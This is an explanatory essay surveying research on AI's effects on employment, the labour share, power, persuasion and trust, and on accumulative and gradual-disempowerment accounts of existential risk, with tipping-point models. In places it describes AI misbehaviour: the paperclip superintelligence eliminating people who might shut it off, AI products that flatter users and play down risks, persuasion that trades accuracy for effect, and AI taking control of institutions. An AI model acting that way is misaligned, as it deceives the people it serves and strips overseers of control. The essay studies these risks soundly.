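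Several studies find little effect. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark whether they used chatbots, and linked the answers to official records up to December 2024. The records rule out an average effect of more than 2 percent, up or down, on users' earnings. Early-career jobs in exposed occupations declined, but firms that adopted AI did not drive the decline. *Large Language Models Small Labor Market Effects*, which also uses Danish records, finds no effect on earnings or hours, even in early-career jobs or in workplaces that invested heavily in AI.

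In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but that total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. In the United States, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* that unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026 had not risen significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees, even after counting those who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed.

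These results conflict less than they seem to. A firm can hire fewer juniors without dismissing anyone or changing its existing staff's pay and hours. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, the decline comes mainly from fewer people moving straight from outside the workforce into a job, so it barely shows in total unemployment. The Danish evidence also stops before AI agents were widespread. Comparing firms that adopted AI with those that didn't would miss any effect on both, such as all employers hiring less because they expected AI to improve.

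It is fairly clear that young people now find it harder to get into jobs exposed to AI. AI is probably part of the reason, since the gap kept widening after interest rates peaked and is widest where people use AI to automate tasks. But the weakening began before ChatGPT, and AI could account for anywhere from a little to most of it.

### The labour share

Evidence that AI has lowered the labour share is much weaker. AI could have lowered it without anyone losing a job, if output grew faster than pay. But the economist Gregory Daco told Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, that America's surprising productivity gains so far predate AI. Crosby reports that corporate profits rose by 9 percent in the second quarter of 2026 alone, but profits can surge for many reasons.

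The shortfall in young people's jobs is too small to explain much of the fall in the labour share, which has dropped by 11 points since 2000. Suppose workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations would normally earn 2 percent of all wages, and employers cut this by 19 percent and kept the money as profit. Total wages would fall by about 0.4 percent, which would lower a labour share of 53 percent by 0.2 points.

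An effect of that size would also be hard to detect. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) gives the labour share for the first quarter of 2026 as 54.1 percent, while Crosby gives 53.7, probably because statisticians revised the figure. That difference is twice the effect in the example. In addition, only 18 percent of American firms reported using AI between November 2025 and January 2026, although about 41 percent of workers were using generative AI in their jobs.

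A larger effect might still be good for many workers. *Resolving the automation paradox* attributes 16 percent of the growth in America's real wages between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share.

### Control of computing, money and data

AI compounds an existing advantage only if it lets those who are ahead grow faster than those behind. Suppose one firm has twice the resources of another. If both grow by 20 percent a year, the larger firm is still twice as big a decade later. If the larger firm grows by 30 percent a year while its rival grows by 20, it ends up about four and a half times as big.

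AI might help the richest companies pull further ahead. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and a company with large profits can buy them before its rivals can. After training the model, the company can serve each extra customer at low cost, so its training cost per customer falls as it gains customers. Those customers also generate data that help to improve the next model. A company whose AI speeds up its own research can extend its lead before anyone else can buy the same help.

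Other forces work against this. Competitors hire each other's staff and copy each other's methods, and some developers let anyone download and run their models. Clarke and Whittlestone expect AI to shift the balance of power towards those with access to it. But they think it is unclear whether the world will become more or less equal, because faster growth might also lift many people out of poverty.

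Companies can turn economic power into political power. In 2021, when Australia proposed to make internet platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted news organisations on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*). The companies and the government eventually reached an agreement. AI also gives governments more power. Watching everyone once took huge numbers of officials and informers, but facial recognition now does some of that work cheaply. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite research from 2019 that found AI surveillance in every major region of the world, in democracies as well as dictatorships. If rulers also came to depend less on their citizens' labour, citizens would lose bargaining power, a worry known as gradual disempowerment.

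None of this measures how much AI has sped up the concentration of power. The large technology companies already dominated search, advertising and online shopping before generative AI, and they might have extended that dominance without it. The number of countries that have bought surveillance systems also does not show how much more control their governments have gained.

### Persuasion, false content and trust

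Nearly all of the decline in Americans' trust in the mass media came before generative AI. In Gallup's surveys, the share with at least a fair amount of trust fell from 72 percent in 1976 to 32 percent in 2016, and was 28 percent in 2025. But during part of that earlier decline, social media companies were already using an older kind of AI to choose what each user saw.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues tested that older kind of AI in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023). For three months around the 2020 American election, they gave some Facebook and Instagram users a feed that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political knowledge and polarisation did not change significantly. They also saw more content from untrustworthy sources, though critics later pointed out that Meta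 had temporarily adjusted its normal algorithm to hold back such content. Three months in one country cannot rule out a slower effect over many years.

Chatbots have larger measured effects on what people believe. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran experiments with about 77,000 people in Britain for *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025). Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, while tailoring its arguments to the individual had a smaller effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

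The same ability can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average and was still lower two months later. In both sets of experiments, however, people had agreed to talk with an AI system. Outside a study, they can end the conversation or hear the opposite case soon afterwards.

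AI also makes convincing fake pictures and recordings cheap to produce. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point out that this lets a politician caught on a genuine recording dismiss it as a fake. They also note that successful disinformation campaigns had relied mainly on crude "cheap fakes", such as edited or mislabelled clips. If crude fakes already work, better ones may make less difference than their quality suggests.

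### AI as an intermediate risk factor

Most writing on existential risk from AI had been about a future system that matches or exceeds humans in general ability and escapes its makers' control. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argued that the AI of 2022 could already raise the chance of existential catastrophe by making other dangers worse. Their paper was among the first to set out this idea systematically, though a survey that Clarke and Whittlestone presented at the same conference covered much of the same ground.

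They build on Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, something that may not destroy humanity's prospects itself but makes it more likely that something else will, or weakens our ability to respond. The standard example is a war between great powers, which might lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen draw a diagram with AI on one side and the established sources of existential risk on the other. Between them are the things AI changes: cybersecurity, the information people receive, and relations between states, companies and citizens. The arrows connecting them are causal claims. In the diagram, tension between states leads to the most dangers, including nuclear war, engineered pandemics and careless development of advanced AI, while surveillance leads only to a repressive regime that lasts indefinitely.

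One of their chains runs from social media to pandemics:

1. AI systems that select posts to hold users' attention spread false claims about a disease. The evidence for this link is mixed. In the Facebook and Instagram experiment, switching off the algorithm increased the amount of untrustworthy content that people saw.
2. People who see the false claims become less willing to protect themselves and others. Here there is experimental support. Loomba and colleagues, in *Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on vaccination intent in the UK and USA* (2021), showed people false claims about the vaccines. The share who said they would definitely accept one fell by about 6 percentage points in each country. They measured intentions, which do not always predict behaviour.
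3. More people catch the disease and die. For vaccines the evidence is strong, since unvaccinated people died of COVID-19 at much higher rates.
4. In a much worse pandemic, the weakened response makes the difference between a disaster and an existential catastrophe. This link has no direct evidence. COVID-19 killed millions of people without threatening humanity's survival, and a far deadlier disease might frighten people into taking precautions whatever they had read online.

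The chain is plausible but weakest at its two ends, where AI comes in and where the harm becomes existential. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen claim no more than this. They call their diagram non-exhaustive, attach no probabilities to it and deliberately say little about AI's benefits. A chatbot that talks people out of conspiracy theories would work against this chain, so identifying a route from AI to catastrophe does not show that AI raises the total risk.

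### Which trends AI has hastened

Entry-level hiring in jobs exposed to AI began to decline before ChatGPT, and AI has probably sped up the decline. Researchers have not yet shown that AI has affected the labour share, the portion of national income that goes to workers. Any effect so far could be smaller than the revisions to the statistics.

AI has also not yet been shown to speed up the concentration of power. There are good reasons to expect that it will, but the evidence consists of examples, with no estimate of how powerful the same companies and governments would have become without AI.

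In public knowledge, chatbots have made it possible for the first time to hold a separate, well-informed argument with each of a million people at once. Cheap, realistic fakes of real people's voices are nearly as new. Their effect on the older decline in trust is unproven, and experiments lasting a few weeks or months are poorly suited to measuring it.

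## How small harms could add up to a catastrophe

None of the trends in work, wealth and public knowledge looks able to end civilisation by itself, but their harms might combine into an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh thinks they could leave society so fragile that a shock would make it collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of the economy, culture and government without such a shock, perhaps while life seems to be going well.

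### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities, might cause an abrupt, large-scale event that drives humanity extinct or permanently reduces its potential.

The usual illustration is Bostrom's story of a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes over computers and factories to make more paperclips, and it gets rid of people because they might switch it off. The more computing power it gains, the better it becomes at gaining more. Nothing in the story limits its growth the way a shortage of prey limits the number of predators.

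According to the accumulative hypothesis, existential risk from AI comes from smaller disruptions that build up and weaken society's ability to absorb a blow and recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. This does not require superintelligence, because many ordinary AI systems can each damage a few parts of society, and damage in one part worsens damage in others. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which greenhouse gas emissions that each seem minor add up to a significant total.

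The harms therefore build up gradually, but the catastrophe comes abruptly. The decline before it need not be steady. In her diagram of the accumulative path, the line zigzags because society partly recovers from some disruptions while becoming more fragile overall.

### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm". By then, five kinds of harm have been growing for years:

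- Fake recordings and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible.
- Criminals break into homes through smart fridges and mirrors, networks of hijacked devices attack power grids, and small laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens.
- Democracies and dictatorships alike watch their citizens, who trust their governments less and behave as if someone were always looking.
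- Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. The United States and China lead rival blocs with separate technologies and financial systems.
- AI systems profile people and single some of them out unfairly, and many no longer dare to express dissent.

Each of these harms removes something a society relies on in an emergency. People who cannot tell real announcements from fake ones may ignore instructions that would save them. Families without work may have no savings to fall back on, and governments in rival blocs may be slow to help each other.

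Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, and already unstable financial markets collapse. Protests and riots spread. False stories that had circulated for years now turn groups against each other and hinder efforts to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks, which used to make only small errors, make worse ones as conditions change. Governments are too busy at home to respond together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

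Recovery fails because every repair depends on something else that has broken. To restart a power grid, engineers need telephones, fuel and spare parts. The suppliers of those things need a working payment system, which needs electricity. A country could normally borrow what it lacked from its neighbours, but in this case their systems have failed too.

The scenario is less convincing about what the earlier harms contribute. Kasirzadeh argues that once society is fragile enough, a modest disturbance could bring it down, but her example is an attack that causes simultaneous blackouts on three continents, which would be a disaster for a healthy society too. To show that the collapse depended on the accumulated harms, she would have to consider the same attack on a world without them.

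It is also unclear why the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to COVID-19, which quickly turned from a regional health crisis into a global emergency. Interconnection explains why a collapse would spread, but not why survivors could never rebuild, and the world did recover from the pandemic. She claims only that an irreversible collapse is possible.

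Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh thinks this complexity reflects reality and wants regulators in each sector to share data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She also calls for computer simulations to test the hypothesis. But she leaves finding the critical thresholds to later research. Until someone can estimate them, it will be hard to tell a society close to collapse from one with many serious but manageable problems.

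### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with large systems that shape people's lives, mainly economies, cultures and states. They call such a system "aligned" when it broadly produces what people want. They make six claims:

1. These systems currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep the systems aligned in two ways. They act deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and they also have influence simply because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
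3. As AI takes over that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. The systems already reward some behaviour that is bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do.
5. Because the systems depend on one another, one that stops serving people can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift in this way, people may become unable to command resources or influence events, and eventually even to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

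The argument relies most on the idea that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Employers have to pay the workers they need, and other firms compete to make what those workers want to buy. Workers who object to what a company is doing can strike or resign. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives it a reason to keep them educated, healthy and reasonably content. Nobody had to design this arrangement, and people may not notice how much it protects them until it is gone.

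AI that does the same work more cheaply removes the need for human workers. A company that keeps its staff out of loyalty may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. The same pressure applies to decisions, since a manager who insists on checking everything slows the firm down. Each replacement can be sensible for the person who makes it, and people can lose influence without any AI system rebelling or seeking power.

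Countries that depend on oil revenue give some idea of what could follow. Governments that earn most of their money from oil depend less on taxing their citizens, and many of them are less accountable as a result. Kulveit and colleagues see these states as a partial precedent for governments that could fund themselves from the output of machines. But Norway also became rich from oil and remained a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a fall in the state's dependence on its people. The comparison is imperfect, because Norway still needs its citizens' work and taxes, and no country has yet been able to do without both.

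### How the economy, culture and the state affect each other

If the economy alone stopped serving people, they could use the state to correct it. Governments have often done this by taxing profits, limiting working hours or breaking up monopolies. Similarly, writers and artists can turn public opinion against a bad government. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI would weaken human influence over the economy, the state and culture at once, so that people could no longer use one to repair another.

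Suppose companies run largely by AI earn most of a country's profits. They pay for lobbying, and parliament relaxes the rules on replacing human staff. More people lose their jobs and spend their days with AI companions and AI-made entertainment, some of which portrays human decision-making as slow and dangerous. Voters then become more willing to let AI systems draft laws and run public services, which makes it easier to relax the rules again.

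AI could also remove a safeguard against harmful cultures. Until now, a way of life could last only if it kept enough people alive and working. The Shakers, a Christian movement that required celibacy, had thousands of members in nineteenth-century America and have almost died out. If AI systems can produce and spread ideas by themselves, an ideology would no longer weaken itself by harming its human followers. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an otherwise critical blog post, calls this a great point but predicts that people will keep rejecting ideas that would kill them as long as they have the money to choose what they watch and read.

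### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks, although they may be better off than before. In absolute disempowerment, they lose the ability to meet their own needs.

Imagine an economy that produces 100 units a year, of which people decide how to use 90. Decades later it produces 1,000 units, but people control only 200. Their living standards may have doubled, but they are disempowered in relative terms because their share has fallen from 90 percent to 20. Now suppose that AI-run companies compete with households for land and electricity and bid up prices until 200 units buy less food and housing than 90 once did. People are then disempowered in absolute terms, even though the economy produces ten times as much. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling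 for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) outlines a similar path, in which AI displaces people from their jobs until they can no longer afford to survive.

A relative loss of influence is harder to call a catastrophe. In a comment on Kulveit's (2025) forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett points out that the aristocracy lost influence during the industrial revolution and that few people regret it. However, aristocrats lost their power to other people and became ordinary citizens with legal rights. Humans who lost power to AI systems would need some other reason to expect good treatment. If they never regained their influence, they would also have no way to object when that treatment changed.

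The main difference from the perfect storm is that people might not notice gradual disempowerment. Kasirzadeh's perfect storm scenario ends in darkness, hunger and war, and everyone in it knows that something has gone badly wrong. Gradual disempowerment could proceed through decades of rising incomes and better medicine, with elections still taking place. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise describes a population that stays numerous and prosperous while losing its say over civilisation's direction. Gradual disempowerment could also make a perfect storm worse, because a society that had handed control of its hospitals and power grids to AI might cope badly with a cyberattack.

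### Whether the owners would lose power too

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that even if AI does all the work, the income would go to the humans who own the machines. These owners could hire AI systems to invest it and let governments tax it to support everyone else. The leaders of the main AI companies and the most powerful countries are also few enough to reach agreements. If their AI advisers were truthful, these leaders would learn that they were losing control while they could still prevent it.

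The post's author therefore expects power to end up with a few people, unless the AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they don't do what people intend. The author guesses that the disempowerment of all humans by well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Ownership may protect people less than this objection suggests, because it depends on the state's willingness to enforce it. Formal authority can also outlast real control. Britain still collects taxes in the name of a king who has no say in how the government spends them. Even if a small elite kept control, the outcome could be an existential catastrophe if nobody could ever remove them. The objection is strongest against the claim that every human would lose power.

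The same post gives its strongest case for disempowerment without any elite in charge. In this scenario, about twenty companies compete to sell AI, and customers prefer products that flatter them and play down future risks. People who hand more control to AI get ahead, and they adopt beliefs that justify doing so. People who want the truth use AI less, so their share of wealth shrinks. The author found this version more convincing than expected.

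### Jedlička's criticism

A slow process at least gives people time to notice it and fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both accounts underestimate how much people would do so. In his view, both accounts treat technology as the force that drives history and people as onlookers.

Jedlička's main criticism is that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, uses only reinforcing feedback, which makes a change grow, as when a frightened crowd frightens more people. He says they leave out balancing feedback, which limits a change, as when a thermostat turns off the heating. He describes several social processes that could work against the reinforcing feedback or send events in another direction.

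One way small harms could add up is through how people interpret them. People respond to what they believe is happening, whether or not it is true. If depositors think a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, workers who blame AI for redundancies may turn against it even if bad management was the cause.

People who share an interpretation can then organise. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and wealth depend on AI, and radicals who have lost work or independence because of it. His historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812. The workers AI threatens today are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI.

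AI's effects would also differ between countries. The European Union, with its stronger protection for workers, may cope with job losses more easily than the United States, while China's government can restrict the technology and what people say about it. Jedlička therefore doubts that AI would spread evenly enough to disempower everyone everywhere.

Even within a family, some people may become attached to AI companions while others show what psychologists call reactance, the urge to win back a freedom they feel someone is taking away.

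### What the two papers say about resistance

Jedlička overstates his case when he says the two papers contain only reinforcing feedback. Kasirzadeh's zigzag line includes partial recoveries, and she wants to find warning signs that balancing feedback is about to stop working. Her scenario also has rival blocs, riots and wars. But resistance in her account tends to make matters worse. Citizens oppose surveillance, governments respond with more of it, and democracy weakens further. She doesn't explain why citizens never win, even though courts and elections have sometimes ended real surveillance programmes.

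Kulveit and colleagues explain why protest might fail. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and an uprising can succeed when soldiers refuse to fire on the crowd. If machines did the work and AI systems ran the police and the army, neither would have the same force. Surveillance could also help a government stop opponents before they organised. A country that chose to keep humans in charge might fall behind others economically and militarily until it had to copy them or submit to them.

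These are good reasons to think resistance would fail late in the process, when AI has already replaced most workers and soldiers. They are much weaker for the decades before that, when governments and companies still need people. Jedlička's criticism applies best to this earlier period. Britain's monarchs kept their titles after losing their power, but they lost it through open conflict. One was beheaded in 1649 after a civil war, and another fled the country in 1688.

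His examples are better evidence that conflict is likely than that it changes the outcome. He concedes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and the power looms stayed. The screenwriters did win limits on how studios could use AI, but their contract covers one industry in one country. Even a large, angry movement might only delay the process.

People may also not feel that they are losing anything. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux says the loss of control could feel like a convenience or a relief. Reactance, the urge to resist threats to one's freedom, depends on noticing the threat, so a gradual and pleasant loss might provoke much less resistance than a sudden one.

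### The social singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI becomes so capable, or improves so quickly, that it transforms the world. Most accounts assume the social upheaval would come with or after this breakthrough, but Jedlička thinks it might come first. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect advanced AI.

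Suppose a leading company announces that its next system will outperform humans at every job. Before the system exists, unions call a general strike and voters elect a government that promises to seize the data centres. The new government stops the project. The forecast has then prevented what it predicted, unlike a rumour of insolvency that makes a sound bank fail. But fear of a rival's breakthrough could instead persuade a government to build the system faster.

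The reaction has to be powerful enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so a protest or a delayed law does not count. Such a reaction would mean the outcome is not fixed, because people's expectations could change where the trend leads. Slow technical progress could then also produce a sharp social change.

Jedlička does not assume that the break would turn out well. People might ignore the warnings, and a government that crushed an uprising might entrench the order its opponents wanted to overthrow. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual accounts for a long time before unrest interrupts them. The idea's weakness is that it is very hard to test. He doesn't specify when one social process would outweigh another, and he says that nobody can reliably predict the timing of such upheavals, so decades of calm would not count as evidence against him.

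### Attempts to model and measure the loss of control

The dispute would be easier to settle if researchers could measure how much influence people were losing. Kulveit and colleagues proposed tracking it in each system, for instance by measuring AI's share of the economy separately from human labour's. But *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* warns that figures on AI use do not distinguish uses that give people more control from uses that take it away. A programmer who has AI write all her code may be losing influence, or she may be building things she could never have built alone.

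In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) measure who can decide rather than who uses AI. They draw on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a question together, and minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. They track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many humans and AI systems they contain.

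In a committee of five people that decides by majority vote, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. If AI systems replace two members, only one of the ten is still entirely human. If they replace a third, no entirely human coalition can win a vote, and the three AI systems can outvote the two remaining people.

Moon and Boudreaux call this "AI enfranchisement", because AI systems gain a role in the decision. In "disenfranchisement", humans drop out of the decision. In "agenda control", an AI system has no vote but chooses which options the voters see. If it picks three of fifty proposals for a committee to vote on, the committee may still be entirely human, and counting the votes would not reveal the AI system's influence.

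At the end of the process, a single minimal coalition decides everything. A human dictator would also fit this description, so it matters who belongs to the coalition as well as how many coalitions there are. The model identifies what to measure, but it is not evidence that governments or companies are moving in this direction.

The largest body of evidence concerns individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. Some users, for example, had Claude write every message to a romantic partner and appeared to send them almost unchanged. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud worked on both this paper and *Gradual Disempowerment*.

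Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Among conversations that users gave feedback on, moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of people who give feedback may have changed. Users also gave moderate and severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average. This is some evidence against counting on reactance, the tendency to resist threats to one's freedom. But a few users later regretted the messages they had sent, so approval at the time does not rule out a later backlash.

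Sharma and colleagues measured something narrower than Kulveit and colleagues fear, since a person can let an AI system run their love life and still vote, earn a living and own a house. They propose that the two are connected because teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone. If the people in those teams mostly approve what AI suggests, more and more of the economy's work would stop reflecting human values, even with humans in every job. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) similarly argues that everyday use may cause harm through repetition, as a system adapts to a user over many conversations, rather than through any single exchange.

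None of these measurements shows whether a loss would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore rates people's influence at a given time on a scale from 0 to 1, and separately considers the chance that they will lose it for good. A country under foreign occupation may score close to 0 and still regain its independence. Boudreaux gives RAND several reasons why influence lost to AI might be harder to recover. The AI systems in control might not give it back, people might have lost the skills to take over, and removing AI from thousands of institutions would be complicated and expensive.

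Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to, which requires keeping people who know how to make those decisions. A hospital, for instance, could switch off its scheduling and diagnostic systems for a day to see whether its staff could cope.

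## How a steady speed-up could end in a sudden break

A trend can move smoothly for decades and still end abruptly. Warming can shrink an ice sheet a little each year until the melting sustains itself. A system can also break because change comes too fast, even if it would have coped with the same change at a slower pace. A third possibility is specific to AI, where systems that help to build their successors could cause a sudden jump in AI progress. A faster pace only brings the first kind of break forward, but it causes the second.

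### Crossing a threshold

The top of Greenland's ice sheet is high up, where the air is cold. As the ice melts, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster. Up to a certain level of warming, snowfall makes up for the loss and the ice sheet settles at a smaller size. Beyond that level, it can't stabilize and keeps shrinking even if the warming stops.

Climate scientists call the parts of the climate that behave like this tipping elements. Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, cites an assessment of 16 of them, which found six likely to tip at 1.5 to 2°C of warming. The six include tropical coral reefs and the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica. The IEA expects warming to exceed 2°C this century. Early findings also suggest that one collapse may set off others.

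A short equation captures the general pattern. Let x describe the state of the system, and let μ (the Greek letter mu) be its margin of safety:

dx/dt = x² − μ.

The left side is the speed at which x changes. While μ is positive, x stays constant at two points. The system is stable at x = −√μ and returns there after a small disturbance. The point x = +√μ is an edge, beyond which x grows faster and faster. Rising pressure shrinks μ, which brings the two points closer together. They meet when μ reaches zero, and once μ falls below zero, x rises from any starting point.

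If the pressure will pass the threshold anyway and stay above it, how fast it rises affects only when the break happens. Growth that brings 2°C of warming forward by two years also brings forward any sudden change triggered at that temperature.

But crossing the threshold does not tip the system at once. Suppose the pressure exceeds the threshold by a small amount m, so that μ = −m. The stable state no longer exists, but x moves slowly through the place where that state was, at a speed of only about m. The whole passage takes roughly π/√m units of time, which is about 31 units when m is 0.01 and about 16 when m is 0.04. If people bring the pressure back below the threshold before x has gone too far, which is known as an overshoot, the system returns to its old state.

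How long there is to reverse warming after it passes a system's threshold depends on how quickly the system responds. Ice sheets respond over centuries or longer, so the world might exceed their threshold for some decades without losing them, whereas a single hot summer can kill much of a coral reef. The warming has to be reversed before the loss occurs. Kemp notes that once the West Antarctic ice sheet has collapsed, cooling the planet back to today's temperature would not restore it.

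Speed matters more in an overshoot, because people take time to react. Suppose governments need 20 years to respond after the pressure crosses the threshold. If the pressure rises twice as fast, it will be twice as far past the threshold when they act, and the system can tolerate that excess for about 30 percent less time. A speed-up can then turn a recoverable overshoot into a permanent loss. AI could also reduce this risk if it shortened the response by making clean energy cheaper sooner.

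### When every level is safe but the speed is not

A magnet moved slowly along the outside of a jar of honey drags a steel ball through the honey. If the magnet moves too fast, the ball falls behind, the pull on it weakens as the gap grows, and it stops following. The ball could have reached any spot in the jar if the magnet had moved slowly enough.

Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, call this rate-dependent tipping, though it also goes by the name of rate-induced tipping. They distinguish it from the disappearance of a stable state, and from cases where random fluctuations knock a system out of a state that still exists. Their simplest example adds one term to the threshold equation:

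dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ.

Here λ (lambda) is an outside condition that rises at a steady rate r, while μ is positive and constant. At any fixed λ, the system has a stable state at x = −λ − √μ and an edge at x = −λ + √μ. Raising λ moves both by the same amount, so they never get closer. Someone who tested the system at one value of λ after another, letting it settle each time, would find no threshold in λ.

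To see what movement does, measure the system's position relative to its moving surroundings by putting y = x + λ. Since λ grows at rate r,

dy/dt = y² − μ + r.

This is the earlier threshold equation with the margin of safety reduced from μ to μ − r, so the margin shrinks as the speed r increases. If r is below μ, the system follows its resting place with a lag. If r is above μ, the right-hand side is positive for every y, so the system has nowhere to settle and eventually breaks away.

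When μ = 1 and λ is not changing, the stable state is at y = −1 and the edge is at y = 1. If λ rises at a rate of 0.75, they move to −0.5 and 0.5, and the system survives with half the distance between them. At a rate of 1.25, neither exists. A system that started at −1 then passes the old edge after about 4.4 units of time, when λ has risen by about 5.5. At a rate of 0.75, the same rise would take about 7.4 units of time and change the surroundings just as much, but the system would survive.

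Whether the system tips depends on how far λ rises as well as how fast. In this model, a system that starts at rest cannot tip if λ rises by less than 2√μ in total, even if the rise is instantaneous. A system may also survive a brief burst of speed, for the same reason that it can survive a brief overshoot.

A system that is already disturbed can tolerate less further change. Ashwin and colleagues calculate the critical rate for different starting points. With μ = 1, it falls from 1 to 0.36 for a system that starts at y = 0.8, close to the edge. Kemp describes a similar historical case, although it concerns the size of a shock rather than its speed. The Maya city-state of Caracol came through one drought with few signs of breakdown, but a later, similar drought coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis. The main difference seems to have been that war and inequality were already tearing the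 city apart the second time.

Peat soil may be a physical example. Microbes give off heat as they break peat down, and they work faster when they are warm. This heat escapes if the air warms slowly, but if the air warms fast enough, the soil can overheat by itself, which climate scientists call a compost bomb. Geoengineering could provide a human example. Governments might one day cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Kemp warns that if a war or pandemic then stopped the spraying, warming that would otherwise take decades would arrive within years. Farms and forests would face much the same final temperature but have far less time to adjust.

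### Applying the model to laws, jobs and institutions

It is tempting to say that AI will break institutions in the same way, since lawmakers and workers also have to follow a moving target. The simplest version of the model that Ashwin and colleagues give shows what one would need to know. When the target moves steadily,

lag = drift ÷ recovery rate,

where the drift is how fast the target moves, and the recovery rate is how fast the system closes a gap. The system tips if the lag exceeds a third quantity, the tipping radius, which is how far behind it can fall and still catch up.

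Suppose that AI advances at a steady pace and that lawmakers close the gap between the law and the technology at a rate of a quarter a year (all these numbers are invented). The law settles four years behind. If AI then advances twice as fast while lawmakers keep closing the gap at the same rate, the law ends up behind by eight years of progress at the original pace. Suppose also that regulation stops working at a gap of six, because inspectors no longer understand what they are inspecting and the good ones resign. Doubling the speed would then cause a breakdown that no single stage of the technology would have caused.

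All three quantities are hard to measure for a real institution. Measuring the drift requires a scale on which to place both the law and the technology, though this is easier for jobs, where one could count how many positions disappear each year. Past factory closures and recessions give some idea of the recovery rate, because they show how long displaced workers take to find comparable work, but a miner who retrained in the 1980s may be a poor guide to a programmer made redundant now. The tipping radius is the hardest to measure, because people learn how much unemployment makes a town's shops close and its young people leave only after it has happened somewhere, and the threshold may differ in the next town.

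Institutions may not behave like the steel ball following the magnet, since a parliament can anticipate change and legislate in advance. The recovery rate may also change, for instance if officials use AI to draft and enforce rules more quickly. Or people may try to stop the moving target instead of following it, as in Jedlička's social singularity. A failure to keep up need not be permanent, either. Ashwin and colleagues give an example of a system with only one resting state, which breaks away from that state but always returns to it eventually.

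So the model establishes that speed alone can be fatal. It provides no evidence that any particular institution is near its critical rate.

### How AI could speed up AI research

The third route begins with a feedback loop. AI systems now help design and train new AI systems, a process known as recursive self-improvement. If better AI speeds up this research, each improvement could make the next one come sooner. In the extreme case, called an intelligence explosion, AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time.

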